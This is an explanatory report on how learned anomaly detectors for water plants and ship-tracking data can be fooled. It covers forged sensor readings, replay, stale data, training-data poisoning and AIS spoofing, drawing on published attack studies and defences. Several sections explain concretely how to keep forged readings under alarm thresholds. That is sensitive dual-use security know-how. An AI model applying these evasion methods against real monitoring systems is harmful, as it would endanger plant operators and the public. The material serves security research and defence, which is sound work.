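# How learned anomaly detectors hold up against forged data and gaps in coverage

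## How learned anomaly detectors work and how their data can be forged or missing

An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal behaviour from past data, scores how far new data depart from it, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Operators of water plants and power grids run such models on streams of sensor readings, and maritime analysts run them on the positions that ships broadcast by radio. These models are appealing because nobody has to list in advance everything that can go wrong. But a detector works only from the data it receives, so anyone who can change or block those data can change its output without touching the model.

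### From readings to an alert

A learned detector is trained on a recording of normal operation. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) describe the usual setup for industrial plants, in which the detector is trained on one recording of normal operation and tested on another in which an intruder causes anomalies. They call such detectors "model-free" because the detectors treat the plant as a black box, whereas "model-based" detectors rely on equations that engineers wrote.

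*Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) names reconstruction as the most common way to compute the score. The typical tool is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses a window of readings into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the window from that list. The list is too short to hold everything, so training pushes the network to keep the regularities that normal data share (when the inflow rises, the level soon follows). Data without those regularities come out distorted. For $s$ sensors over $w$ time steps, with $x$ the readings and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version, the score is the mean squared error:

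$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{sw}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\left(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\right)^2$$

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of simulated aircraft engines, sets the threshold at $\tau = \mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the training data and $\lambda$ is, for example, 2.5. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

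In an invented example, a water tank has three sensors (inflow, level, outflow), each scaled from 0 to 1, and the detector uses a window of one time step. If the training scores have mean 0.0004 and standard deviation 0.0002, the threshold with $\lambda = 2.5$ is 0.0009.

| What is happening | Readings the detector receives | Reconstruction | Score | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal running | 0.60, 0.50, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.51, 0.60 | 0.0003 | no |
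| Someone opens a drain valve | 0.60, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.0143 | yes |
| Valve open, outflow reading forged | 0.60, 0.50, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.51, 0.60 | 0.0003 | no |
| Normal running, outflow reading lost and stored as 0 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.57, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.0592 | yes |
| Valve open, outflow reading lost and replaced by the last good value | 0.60, 0.50, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.51, 0.60 | 0.0003 | no |

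In the second row, the squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.0400; their mean is 0.0143, about sixteen times the threshold. In the third and fifth rows, the detector receives the same numbers as in the first, so it must return the same score, however good the network is. The fourth row is a false alarm caused by a gap. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists missing values, along with spikes and odd trends, among the things an autoencoder struggles to rebuild. Whether a gap triggers an alert or hides an anomaly can therefore depend on how the software was set up to fill it.

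The other common score comes from forecasting. A model reads the last stretch of data and predicts the next $p$ steps, and the score is the mean squared gap between prediction and arrival, which Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, write as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=i+1}^{i+p}\left\|x_k-\hat{x}_k\right\|^2$$

If the tank's level has stood at 0.50 for an hour, the forecasting model predicts 0.50, and a reading of 0.44 adds a squared error of 0.0036. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) suggests that forecasting might be better at catching values that are normal in general but wrong for their moment, at least in fast-changing series. But forecasting is vulnerable to forgery because the model bases each prediction on recent readings, including false ones. A forger who moves the readings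 slowly away from the true values can therefore shift the predictions too.

Most papers screened for *Unified Taxonomy* keep the threshold constant over time. Zhong and colleagues consider this brittle because scores shift when operating conditions change. For example, a plant that moves to a summer schedule may produce higher scores even when nothing is wrong.

### Counting hits and false alarms

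Suppose the tank's detector goes through 1,000 windows, of which 50 contain a real anomaly.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous windows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal windows | 38 | 912 | 950 |

Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real anomalies: 40 of 78, or 51%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 0.625. (Published F1 values need some care, since Zhong and colleagues warn that one popular way of counting hits inflates them.)

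With a false alarm rate of 4%, nearly half of this detector's alerts are false because normal windows outnumber anomalous ones by nineteen to one. The same imbalance makes accuracy almost useless as a measure. This detector classifies 95.2% of the windows correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would reach 95.0%. Erba and Tippenhauer judge detectors by recall for this reason.

A successful forgery lowers recall. If an attacker hides all 50 anomalies, the detector misses the 40 it would have caught, so recall falls to zero while the false alarm rate stays at 4%. An operator who watches the daily number of false alarms would see no change. The operator also can't calculate recall in daily use, because that requires a record of the anomalies that really happened.

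### Forging, withholding and poisoning

Spoofing means deliberately sending or inserting false data so that a receiver or detector accepts it as real. Spoofing meant to make a detector miss a real anomaly, as with the drain valve, is called a concealment attack. Erba and Tippenhauer list the usual ways to forge readings: replaying an old recording, adding a constant bias, letting the value drift slowly from the truth, or inserting random values. Crude forgeries can be enough. In their experiments, even a constant value brought a published detector's recall to zero.

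The effect of a forged reading also depends on where it enters the system. In a plant, small industrial computers (programmable logic controllers, or PLCs) read the sensors, command the pumps, and pass the readings to a supervisory system where the detector runs. A reading forged between sensor and controller misleads the controller as well as the detector, so the plant starts to behave wrongly. If the reading is forged between controller and detector, it has no direct effect on the water, but it can hide the actions of someone who is manipulating the pumps by other means. Industrial protocols typically have neither authentication nor encryption, so messages are easy to forge in either place once an attacker has access.

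Withholding means deliberately stopping a signal, for example by switching off a ship's transponder. It takes much less skill than forgery, and it leaves a gap in the data rather than a plausible value. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model may have, including control of training data, control of test data and the ability to query the model. The list has no entry for stopping an input, which may help explain why researchers so often study forged data and missing data separately.

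Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain a detector. In the tank example, suppose 15% of the training windows contain the open drain valve, each with the score of 0.0143 from the table. The mean of the training scores then rises to about 0.0025 and their standard deviation to about 0.0050, so the same rule sets the threshold at 0.0149. The detector no longer flags the open valve, even though the live data are genuine and the network is intact. In practice the autoencoder would probably also learn to rebuild the open-valve pattern, which would help the attacker further. NIST separates such training-time attacks from attacks on a deployed model, but a backdoor attack involves both, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later inserts it into live data to trigger the error.

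How much damage an attacker can do depends on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. NIST calls everything in between a gray-box attack, such as when the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters. In the tank example, an attacker who knew the threshold and the reconstruction could calculate which forged readings would go undetected. If the reconstruction barely changes, any outflow reading between about 0.55 and 0.65 keeps the error below 0.0009. An adaptive attacker knows the detector or its defence and designs the forgery to evade it. NIST insists on testing against such attackers because researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked sound against weak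 attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

An attacker who knows everything about the detector may still control only one sensor out of fifty. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this situation to replaying old security-camera footage of a public square, where anyone who can check the weather independently can catch the replay. In the tank, the forged outflow of 0.58 agrees with the other sensors only at first. The level soon drops, and unless the attacker can also forge the level reading, the readings show the tank emptying while inflow exceeds outflow. An attacker who controls all the sensors can remove that contradiction, at least if the detector has no other source of data.

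### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians' terms for missing data go back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. Writers usually credit him with three categories. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the 1976 paper defined "missing at random" but never mentioned "missing completely at random", so the full set of names came later.

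*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains three kinds of missing data using the example of a weighing scale. If the scale's battery dies, the gaps have nothing to do with how heavy the objects were, and the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone recorded the surface each time, the recorded surface explains the gaps, and the data are missing at random (MAR). If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the gaps depend on the missing weights themselves, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

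Let $y$ be the complete data, including the unrecorded values, and $m$ the pattern of gaps. Under MCAR, the probability $P(m \mid y)$ is the same for every $y$. Under MAR, it is the same for all $y$ that agree on the recorded values. Under MNAR, it varies with the unrecorded values even when the recorded ones are the same.

A ship that goes silent to fish illegally produces MNAR gaps, because the fishing both causes the gaps and is what they hide. This is also called informative missingness. In an invented example of how much it can distort the data, a ship fishes illegally for 50 of 1,000 hours and switches off its transponder for 35 of those 50. In the other 950 hours, poor reception loses the signal 95 times.

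An analyst who uses only the hours with a signal finds illegal fishing in 15 of 870, or 1.7%, although the true share is 5%. Among the silent hours, the share is 35 of 130, or 27%, so silence is only weak evidence of illegal fishing. A rule that raised an alert at every silent hour would have a recall of 70% and a precision of 27%, and bad reception would cause most of its alerts. The analyst also cannot work out the figure of 35 from the recorded signals, because they are equally consistent with a ship that never fished in silence. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests either finding more data about the causes of the gaps or running what-if analyses to see how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. For ships, the first option mainly requires data on coverage, meaning where, when and how often receivers can pick up a ship's signal.

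### What ships broadcast, and who can falsify it

Ships report their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The SOLAS convention on safety at sea requires it on ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages and on passenger vessels, among others. According to Kessler and Zorri's *AIS Spoofing*, a ship that is not turning reports its position every ten seconds below 14 knots, every six seconds from 14 to 23 knots, and every two seconds above that. Ships send their name, type and destination in a separate message every six minutes. A ship at anchor reports its position only every three minutes, according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

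Other ships and coastal stations can receive these messages within roughly 20 to 30 nautical miles. Farther out, reception depends on satellites, and AIS has a shorter message designed for this long-range use. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, says ships should keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. A ship whose messages are missing may therefore have broken a rule, had a lawful reason to turn AIS off, or transmitted as usual with no receiver in range.

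The messages that do arrive contain many errors even when no attacker is involved. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2025) describes tanker records from the Baltic Sea that list ships on the open sea as "moored" and give a moored ship's speed as 102 knots. A detector for ships has to learn normal behaviour from data like these.

AIS messages have no authentication or signature to prove who sent them, and receivers treat the reported position as correct. To show how easy forgery is, Kessler and Zorri built a false voyage into the port of Rotterdam for USS Lake Champlain, a US Navy cruiser decommissioned in 2023. The route covers 9.28 nautical miles in 90 minutes, which requires about 540 messages at one position every ten seconds (the paper gives 5,350, apparently a tenfold error). They fed the messages into chart software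 because broadcasting them would be illegal in most countries.

A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. Most AIS transponders take their position from a built-in GPS receiver. In GPS spoofing, somebody transmits counterfeit satellite signals, the receiver computes a wrong position, and the transponder broadcasts it. The crew may not know where they are, and other ships within reach of the false signal are likely to report wrong positions at the same time. In self-spoofing, the GPS reception is fine but people on board falsify the report, usually to hide illegal fishing or a breach of sanctions, while neighbouring ships continue to report correctly.

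An outsider can also impersonate an uninvolved ship. In June 2021, false tracks showed two NATO warships sailing from Odessa to Sevastopol while photographs showed them docked in Odessa. An impersonator's radio signal comes from another transmitter, whereas under GPS spoofing and self-spoofing the signal still comes from the real ship at its real position.

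## Forged sensor readings in water plants

Two studies measured how well forged readings can hide an intruder's actions from a water plant's anomaly detector. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) asked how many sensors a forger has to control. A year later, Erba and Tippenhauer asked which physical regularities a learned detector actually checks. The detectors they attacked date from 2016 to 2019, and tests of newer designs are still patchy.

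### The plants and their data

Both studies used standard data sets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that turns raw water into drinking water in six stages. WADI (Water Distribution) is a second testbed at the same university, with reservoirs, consumer tanks and booster pumps under three controllers. The BATADAL data come from a simulation of a town's water network with seven tanks, eleven pumps and five valves under nine controllers. A competition in 2016 and 2017 used them to compare detectors.

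| Data set | Source | Variables | Normal operation | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT | real testbed | 51, every second | 7 days | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | real testbed | 82 (of 103), every second | 14 days | 15 in 2 days |
| BATADAL | simulation | 43, every hour | 365 days | 14 |

The variables include pump and valve states as well as readings from actual sensors, but both studies call all of them sensors. The attacks manipulate the plant. In one BATADAL attack, the intruder lowers a tank's reported level, so a controller keeps a valve open and the tank overflows.

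The published BATADAL attacks already contained forged data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) explain in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* that the data set's makers had replaced what the controllers sent to the supervisory server with data from the same hour of normal operation. Erba and colleagues wanted to add their own concealment, so they simulated the attacks again without the forged data and took readings every 15 minutes.

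In both studies, the forger changes only the data sent from the controllers to the supervisory server, to cover for an intruder who disturbs the plant by another route. Stuxnet, the malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges, similarly hid its effects by replaying old readings. But a forger on a real network may well not control every reading. Pumping stations are typically kilometres from the reservoirs, and each site has its own controller, so breaking into one controller gives access to only some sensors.

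### Hiding an anomaly with a few sensors

The main target of the 2019 study was an autoencoder that Taormina and Galelli published in 2018. It raises an alert when the mean squared reconstruction error passes the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. It averages the error over a short window (45 minutes on BATADAL, 60 seconds on WADI) to avoid false alarms. Without forged readings, it flagged 60% of the time steps during which an attack was under way on BATADAL and 68% on WADI (a recall of 0.60 and 0.68), with a false alarm rate of 1% on both.

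Erba and colleagues treat the forger's task as a minimisation with a constraint. Let $x_i$ be the true reading of sensor $i$, $\delta_i$ the forger's change to it, and $\hat{x}_i$ the detector's reconstruction from the forged data. The forger looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{x}_i-(x_i+\delta_i)\right)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_0\le k$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of readings changed, out of $n$. The forger doesn't need the true minimum, because any error below the alarm threshold will do. The forged values also have to be ready before the next readings are due.

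An invented example shows why a small $k$ can be enough. A detector watches 82 sensors with a threshold of 0.0009, so the squared errors can add up to 0.0738 before it raises an alert. Someone opens a drain valve, which causes squared errors of 0.040, 0.030, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 at five sensors. The other 77 sensors contribute 0.020 together. The sum is 0.125, so the detector raises an alert. If the forger brings the two largest errors down to 0.001 each, the sum falls to 0.057 and there is no alert, although three sensors still show the open valve. (In a real autoencoder, each forged input also shifts the reconstruction of the other sensors, which may help or hurt the forger.)

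Erba and colleagues compared two kinds of forger. The full-knowledge forger has the detector's parameters and threshold, and can test readings on a copy of the detector before sending them. A search adjusts one reading at a time, within its normal range, until the score is low enough or the search runs out of attempts.

The eavesdropping forger knows only that the plant runs some reconstruction-based detector. Testing readings on the live detector could set off an alarm, so the forger instead records the plant's normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. The forger then passes anomalous readings through this autoencoder, which outputs values closer to normal operation, and sends those values to the server.

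As a baseline, they also tested replay, in which the forger sends readings recorded at the same hour some days earlier. The table gives the detector's recall after each forgery. The figures are from the first author's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023), which reprints the full results.

| Data | Sensors controlled | Full knowledge | Eavesdropping | Replay |
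| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WADI (0.68 without forgery) | 2 of 82 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| WADI | 4 of 82 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| WADI | 30 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| WADI | 82 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| BATADAL (0.60 without forgery) | 2 of 43 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 43 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| BATADAL | 25 of 43 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| BATADAL | 43 of 43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

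By altering four of WADI's 82 sensors, the full-knowledge forger cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The eavesdropper cut it to 0.27 with four sensors, but was less effective with thirty. Erba and colleagues explain that adding sensors doesn't always help the eavesdropper because some sets of sensors fit the plant's physical rules better than others. The detector was harder to fool on BATADAL, where altering two sensors barely changed recall and the full-knowledge forger only cut it to 0.35 with four.

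These are best cases for the forger, because Erba and colleagues chose, for each attack, the sensors that an unconstrained forger had changed most often. A real intruder can forge only the readings sent to the controller they have broken into. When the researchers limited the forger to one controller's sensors, recall on WADI fell to 0.12 with full knowledge and to 0.36 with eavesdropping. On BATADAL it fell to 0.34 in both cases. When the eavesdropper could read, as well as forge, only that controller's data, recall still fell to 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL. Hand-picking the sensors therefore matters less than one might suspect, at least on WADI.

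The eavesdropper did not need long recordings either. With a random 5% of the normal data and control of all sensors, the eavesdropper cut recall to 0.22 on BATADAL. On WADI, where 5% is about 16 hours, the main text reports a recall of 0.24, lower than with the full recording. An appendix also gives 0.50, without explaining the difference.

The eavesdropper's method uses no knowledge of the detector's design, so Erba and colleagues tried it on two other kinds of network trained on BATADAL: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along the series. With all 43 sensors forged, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the CNN. With four sensors forged, it fell to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. Erba and colleagues conclude that the attack works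 regardless of which reconstruction-based detector is used. That seems a broad conclusion to draw from three networks, all scored by the same kind of error on the same simulated town, but the attack clearly transferred to the two added networks.

The researchers also ran a live trial on the WADI testbed, with a detector trained on 15 hours of normal operation. They manipulated the plant's pumps and valves in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the readings were unaltered and none when either forger altered them. These results are limited because there were only five events, the forger could change every reading, and the researchers simulated the interception of the traffic. The trial does show that forgeries can be produced fast enough for live use, since the eavesdropper's network needed about 5 milliseconds per forgery and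 readings arrived every 10 seconds.

### Why partial replay raises alarms

Replay requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector, and it hid the BATADAL attacks completely when the attacker controlled every sensor. But when the attacker controlled only 25 of the 43 sensors, replay exposed time steps that the detector would otherwise have missed, raising recall to 0.94 from 0.60 without forgery.

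The reason is a contradiction between readings, like the one that exposed the forged outflow in the tank. If an attacker starts a pump at night and replays the previous night's flow reading of zero, a pressure gauge downstream of the pump still shows a high value. The training data never contain that combination, so the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly and the error grows. Erba and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, a value that is abnormal only in relation to the others.

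A forger who replays $k$ of $n$ readings creates $k(n-k)$ pairs in which one reading is old and the other is current. This is a rough count that the paper does not make. For BATADAL, where $n=43$, it gives 156 pairs at $k=4$, 450 at $k=25$, 120 at $k=40$ and none at $k=43$. Recall after replay was 0.68, 0.94, 0.25 and 0 at those points. The count matches recall only loosely, since some pairs of sensors are almost unrelated, but it explains why replaying a middling number of readings is worst for the forger.

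Operators can't count on partial replay to raise more alarms, although Erba and colleagues say it does when less than 95% of the readings are replayed. In their own results, replaying 40 of BATADAL's 43 readings (93%) cut recall to 0.25, and replaying 70 of WADI's 82 (85%) cut it to 0.55. On WADI, replaying between two and ten well-chosen readings also lowered recall, presumably because those sensors carried most of the evidence and their normal-looking values removed more error than the mismatches with other readings added. Plain replay of all the sensors of one BATADAL controller cut recall to 0.36, nearly as low as the two more elaborate forgeries did.

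### Three kinds of consistency

Partial replay fails because it breaks a physical relation that the detector has learned. Erba and Tippenhauer used forgeries to test whether a detector checks such relations. If a forgery breaks a known relation and the detector raises no alarm, the detector is not checking that relation.

They start from the standard description of a controlled physical system, in which $x_t$ is the state of the plant at time $t$, $u_t$ the commands to pumps and valves, and $y_t$ the sensor readings:

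$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+Du_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the plant's state changes from one moment to the next, and $C$ and $D$ describe how the sensor readings depend on that state. Three properties of normal data follow.

- Spatial consistency means that readings taken at the same moment fit together. All of them reflect the same $x_t$ and $u_t$ through $C$ and $D$.
- Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from what came before, as $A$ and $B$ dictate.
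- Statistical consistency means that a reading keeps its usual distribution, including its average, its spread and the noise of the sensor.

If a tank has a base of 20 square metres, an inflow of 30 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 20, its level rises by half a metre every hour. Gauge readings of 2.0 metres at noon and 3.5 metres at one o'clock would therefore break temporal consistency. If a second gauge on the same tank showed 1.2 metres at noon, the readings would break spatial consistency. A gauge that normally jitters by a centimetre but shows exactly 2.000 metres all day would break statistical consistency.

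Erba and Tippenhauer then built forgeries that need no physical model of the plant. A constant forgery replaces each reading with the sensor's long-term average. It has no jumps, so it should pass a simple temporal check, but its distribution is wrong. A random forgery draws values with the sensor's usual mean and standard deviation, so its distribution is roughly right, but the values change over time in physically impossible ways. A full replay of old readings keeps all three properties except at its start and end, where the old readings may not match the current ones.

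### Four detectors against simple forgeries

The 2020 study tested these forgeries on four published detectors, none of which is a neural network. The table gives each detector's recall when the readings from all its sensors are forged.

| Detector | No forgery | Constant | Random | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASAD, on one SWaT sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Invariant rules, on BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
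| Autoregressive model, on one BATADAL sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine, on simulated SWaT data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

PASAD, which Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren published in 2018, monitors a single sensor. It reduces each stretch of readings to a point based on the main patterns in the training data, then measures how far that point lies from the average of the normal points. A forged series that stays around the sensor's mean therefore lands near this average, even if its course over time is implausible.

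The invariant detector, by Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), searches the training data for rules that link the states of pumps and valves to sensor readings. For example, a rule might be that a level rises whenever a certain pump runs. If all values are forged as constants, no pump appears to start and no level appears to change, so the rules' conditions are never met and no rule can fail. Random values did break rules, because they included forged pump and valve states. When the forger instead held those states constant or sent values that match no known state, recall fell to 0.05. The detector's rules connect many sensors, which should have helped it detect forgery of only a few readings, but forging 4 of 43 readings with constants or replayed values reduced recall to about 0.01.

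The autoregressive model, based on work by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), predicts a sensor's next value from its last 20 values and adds up the prediction errors. When the forged readings were all the same value near the sensor's average, the model predicted almost the same value, so the errors nearly disappeared and recall was 0. Random values with the sensor's full spread produced large errors and slightly more alerts than the real anomalies had. Reducing the spread to 80% cut recall to 0.05, although the forged series still fluctuated in a way that water pressure does not.

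Only a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, resisted the forgeries. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) trained it on simulated traces of normal operation and of operation under altered control programs. Each example contains three sensor readings at one moment and the same three readings 100 time steps later. Under constant and random forgeries, its recall, the share of anomalies it detected, stayed at 1.00. Replaying one of the three sensors lowered recall to 0.96, replaying two lowered it to 0.77, and replaying all three hid the anomalies.

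Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of the SVM to find out why it resisted forgeries. Without the later readings, a constant forgery set at each sensor's median reduced recall to 0. With two moments in time but only one sensor, every forgery reduced recall to 0.02 or below. The detector therefore needs to compare readings across both sensors and time. A version trained only on normal data still caught every constant and random forgery, so training on anomalous examples was not the cause of the resistance, though the false alarm rate without them was 14% instead of 4%.

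The results for the four detectors are not equally reliable. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of them from their descriptions, and they could not reproduce the published performance of the invariant detector on SWaT or WADI. The autoregressive model's detection rate could not fall far, since it caught only 28% of the anomalous time steps to begin with. The SVM did well on three sensors in a simulator, but a plant can have fifty or a hundred. The study also left out attacks computed against the SVM itself, so its result covers only forgers who do not know the detector. Their follow-up, *White-box concealment attacks against anomaly detectors for cyber-physical systems* (2023), showed that full-knowledge concealment also works on detectors other than neural networks.

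*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) is a revised version of the 2020 study. It drops the SVM, keeps the other three detectors and adds the autoencoder, LSTM and CNN from the first study. It tests them with three probes, each meant to break a single property. Partial replay breaks spatial consistency, replaying old readings in shuffled order breaks temporal consistency, and stale data breaks statistical consistency. In the stale-data probe, the forger blocks new readings, so the server keeps using the last ones it received. All six detectors were generally susceptible, and for each of them at least one of these crude forgeries worked better than attacks designed specifically against neural networks.

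An intruder can create a false signal just by withholding the real one. When readings stop arriving, the server fills the gap by repeating the last value, now stale, so the intruder does not have to send false data or even read the traffic. The same thing happened in the last row of the tank example, where a lost outflow reading hid an open valve.

Researchers had missed these weaknesses partly because of gaps in the public datasets. According to Erba, none of the three datasets contains a full replay, a shuffled replay or stale data from the monitoring network, and only BATADAL includes a partial replay. A detector can therefore do well on the recorded attacks without being tested on readings forged to hide an attack.

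### Newer detectors

Since then, many researchers have moved to graph neural networks, which treat each sensor as a node and learn which sensors influence one another. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, tested two of them, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) and its extension TopoGDN. Both predict each sensor's next reading with the help of the recent readings of related sensors. For sensor $i$, the prediction error is

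$$\xi_i=\left|x_i-\hat{x}_i\right|$$

and the detector flags the sensor when this error, scaled by its usual median and spread, passes a threshold.

Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that the operator has secured the most important sensor, so the forger cannot change its reading $x_i$. The forger can still change the readings of a limited number of other sensors, and so shift the prediction $\hat{x}_i$. Suppose a tank's true level has climbed to 0.80 when the network would normally predict 0.50. The error of 0.30 is large enough for the detector to flag. If forged readings from a flow meter push the prediction up to 0.78, the error shrinks to 0.02, and the detector misses the dangerous level even though the tank's reading is accurate. Forged readings can also cause a false alarm by pushing the prediction away from a normal reading.

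The forger in this test knows which sensors the network connects but does not have full access to the model. The attack chooses its targets by using a tool for explaining the network's outputs to rank the sensors by their influence on the protected one. On three data sets, including SWaT, the attack reduced the detectors' F1 by 36 to 50% on average. Both false alarms and misses lower F1, so this figure isn't comparable with the drops in recall from the earlier studies. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target sensor is "entirely ineffective" if its neighbours are open to attack. That is too strong, since the detectors typically kept at least half of their F1. But the weakness clearly persists in graph detectors, and it comes from the links between sensors that make these detectors attractive.

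Results from two closely related graph networks don't show how well other designs would perform, such as transformers, which weigh all parts of a long series against each other, or physics-informed networks, which have known equations built into their training. Both designs still share the limit seen in the tank example, where identical data had to produce identical scores. Built-in equations don't help against a full replay, because the old readings came from real water and satisfy the equations too. At most, a better model may detect the jump in the readings when the replay starts.

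### What defences achieve

Authentication is the obvious remedy, because if sensors sign their readings, any change made on the network can be detected. Erba and colleagues accept that signing every signal would prevent such forgery, but they mention the cost and did not test it. Plants also run decades-old equipment that cannot sign its readings. Erba examined newer products that use OPC UA, a modern industrial protocol with security features, and found that it was often impossible to deploy them securely. An intruder who breaks into the server can also change the readings after their signatures have been checked.

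The recall figures for small $k$ suggest what operators would gain by securing only some of the sensors. On BATADAL, if authentication left three sensors open, recall would fall only from 0.60 to 0.51 under the full-knowledge attack. On WADI, two open sensors were enough to lower it from 0.68 to 0.25. In both cases the open sensors are the ones that suited the forger best, so an operator who secured those and left others open would do better. But the best sensors to forge differed from attack to attack, and Xaviar and Ardakanian showed that a detector can still misjudge a secured sensor because of its neighbours.

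The server could also test the plant actively by adding small random changes to its commands and checking that the readings respond. Readings replayed from an earlier recording would not respond to these changes. Erba and colleagues explicitly assume a passive server, so their success rates do not apply to plants that use this check.

Adversarial training is the usual defence for image classifiers. Developers generate manipulated inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. Erba and colleagues argue that this does not carry over to reconstruction-based detectors, which train only on normal data and have no class for attacks, but they did not test this. Their argument is not conclusive, because Chen, Poskitt and Sun generated anomalous training data for their detector by altering control programs. However, when Erba and Tippenhauer retrained that detector without those data, it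 resisted constant and random forgeries just as well, so this result gives no sign that the anomalous examples help.

Other claims of robustness depend on the strength of the attack used in the test. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that their autoencoder was robust to forged inputs, but Erba and Tippenhauer point out that the test used a weakened version of the 2019 attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes forged level and flow readings on SWaT, optimised to keep the accumulated error at every sensor below the alarm threshold. A certified defence would offer a proof of robustness instead of test results, but only for changes of limited size.

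Erba and Tippenhauer note that a human operator would easily spot their forged constant and random series. A rule that raises an alert when a normally varying sensor stops changing would catch the constant ones, but it could also raise false alarms, because many readings stay constant for long stretches of normal operation. A forger could also evade the rule by adding a little noise. Random values with half the normal spread reduced the autoregressive model's recall to 0.005, almost as low as constant values did.

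The most promising result comes from Erba's thesis, which combines several detectors so that each checks consistencies the others miss. Erba reports that this ensemble withstood every concealment attack he tried on it, including the eavesdropper's, and still detected the original anomalies well. He tested it on BATADAL with forgeries he had helped design, which were not aimed at the ensemble. Citing earlier work, he writes that against an attacker who knows the detector in detail, a countermeasure can at best delay the attack or reduce the damage. The ensemble also has to learn from clean data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines the separate danger of retraining on corrupted readings, using eleven detectors on SWaT.

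## Forged data in the training set

Normal behaviour usually changes over time, as pumps wear, a plant changes its product or a fishing fleet follows the season, and a detector trained on last year's data begins to raise false alarms. Engineers call this change concept drift, and they usually respond by retraining the detector on recent data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two recordings made at different times on one testbed, in which the drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless.

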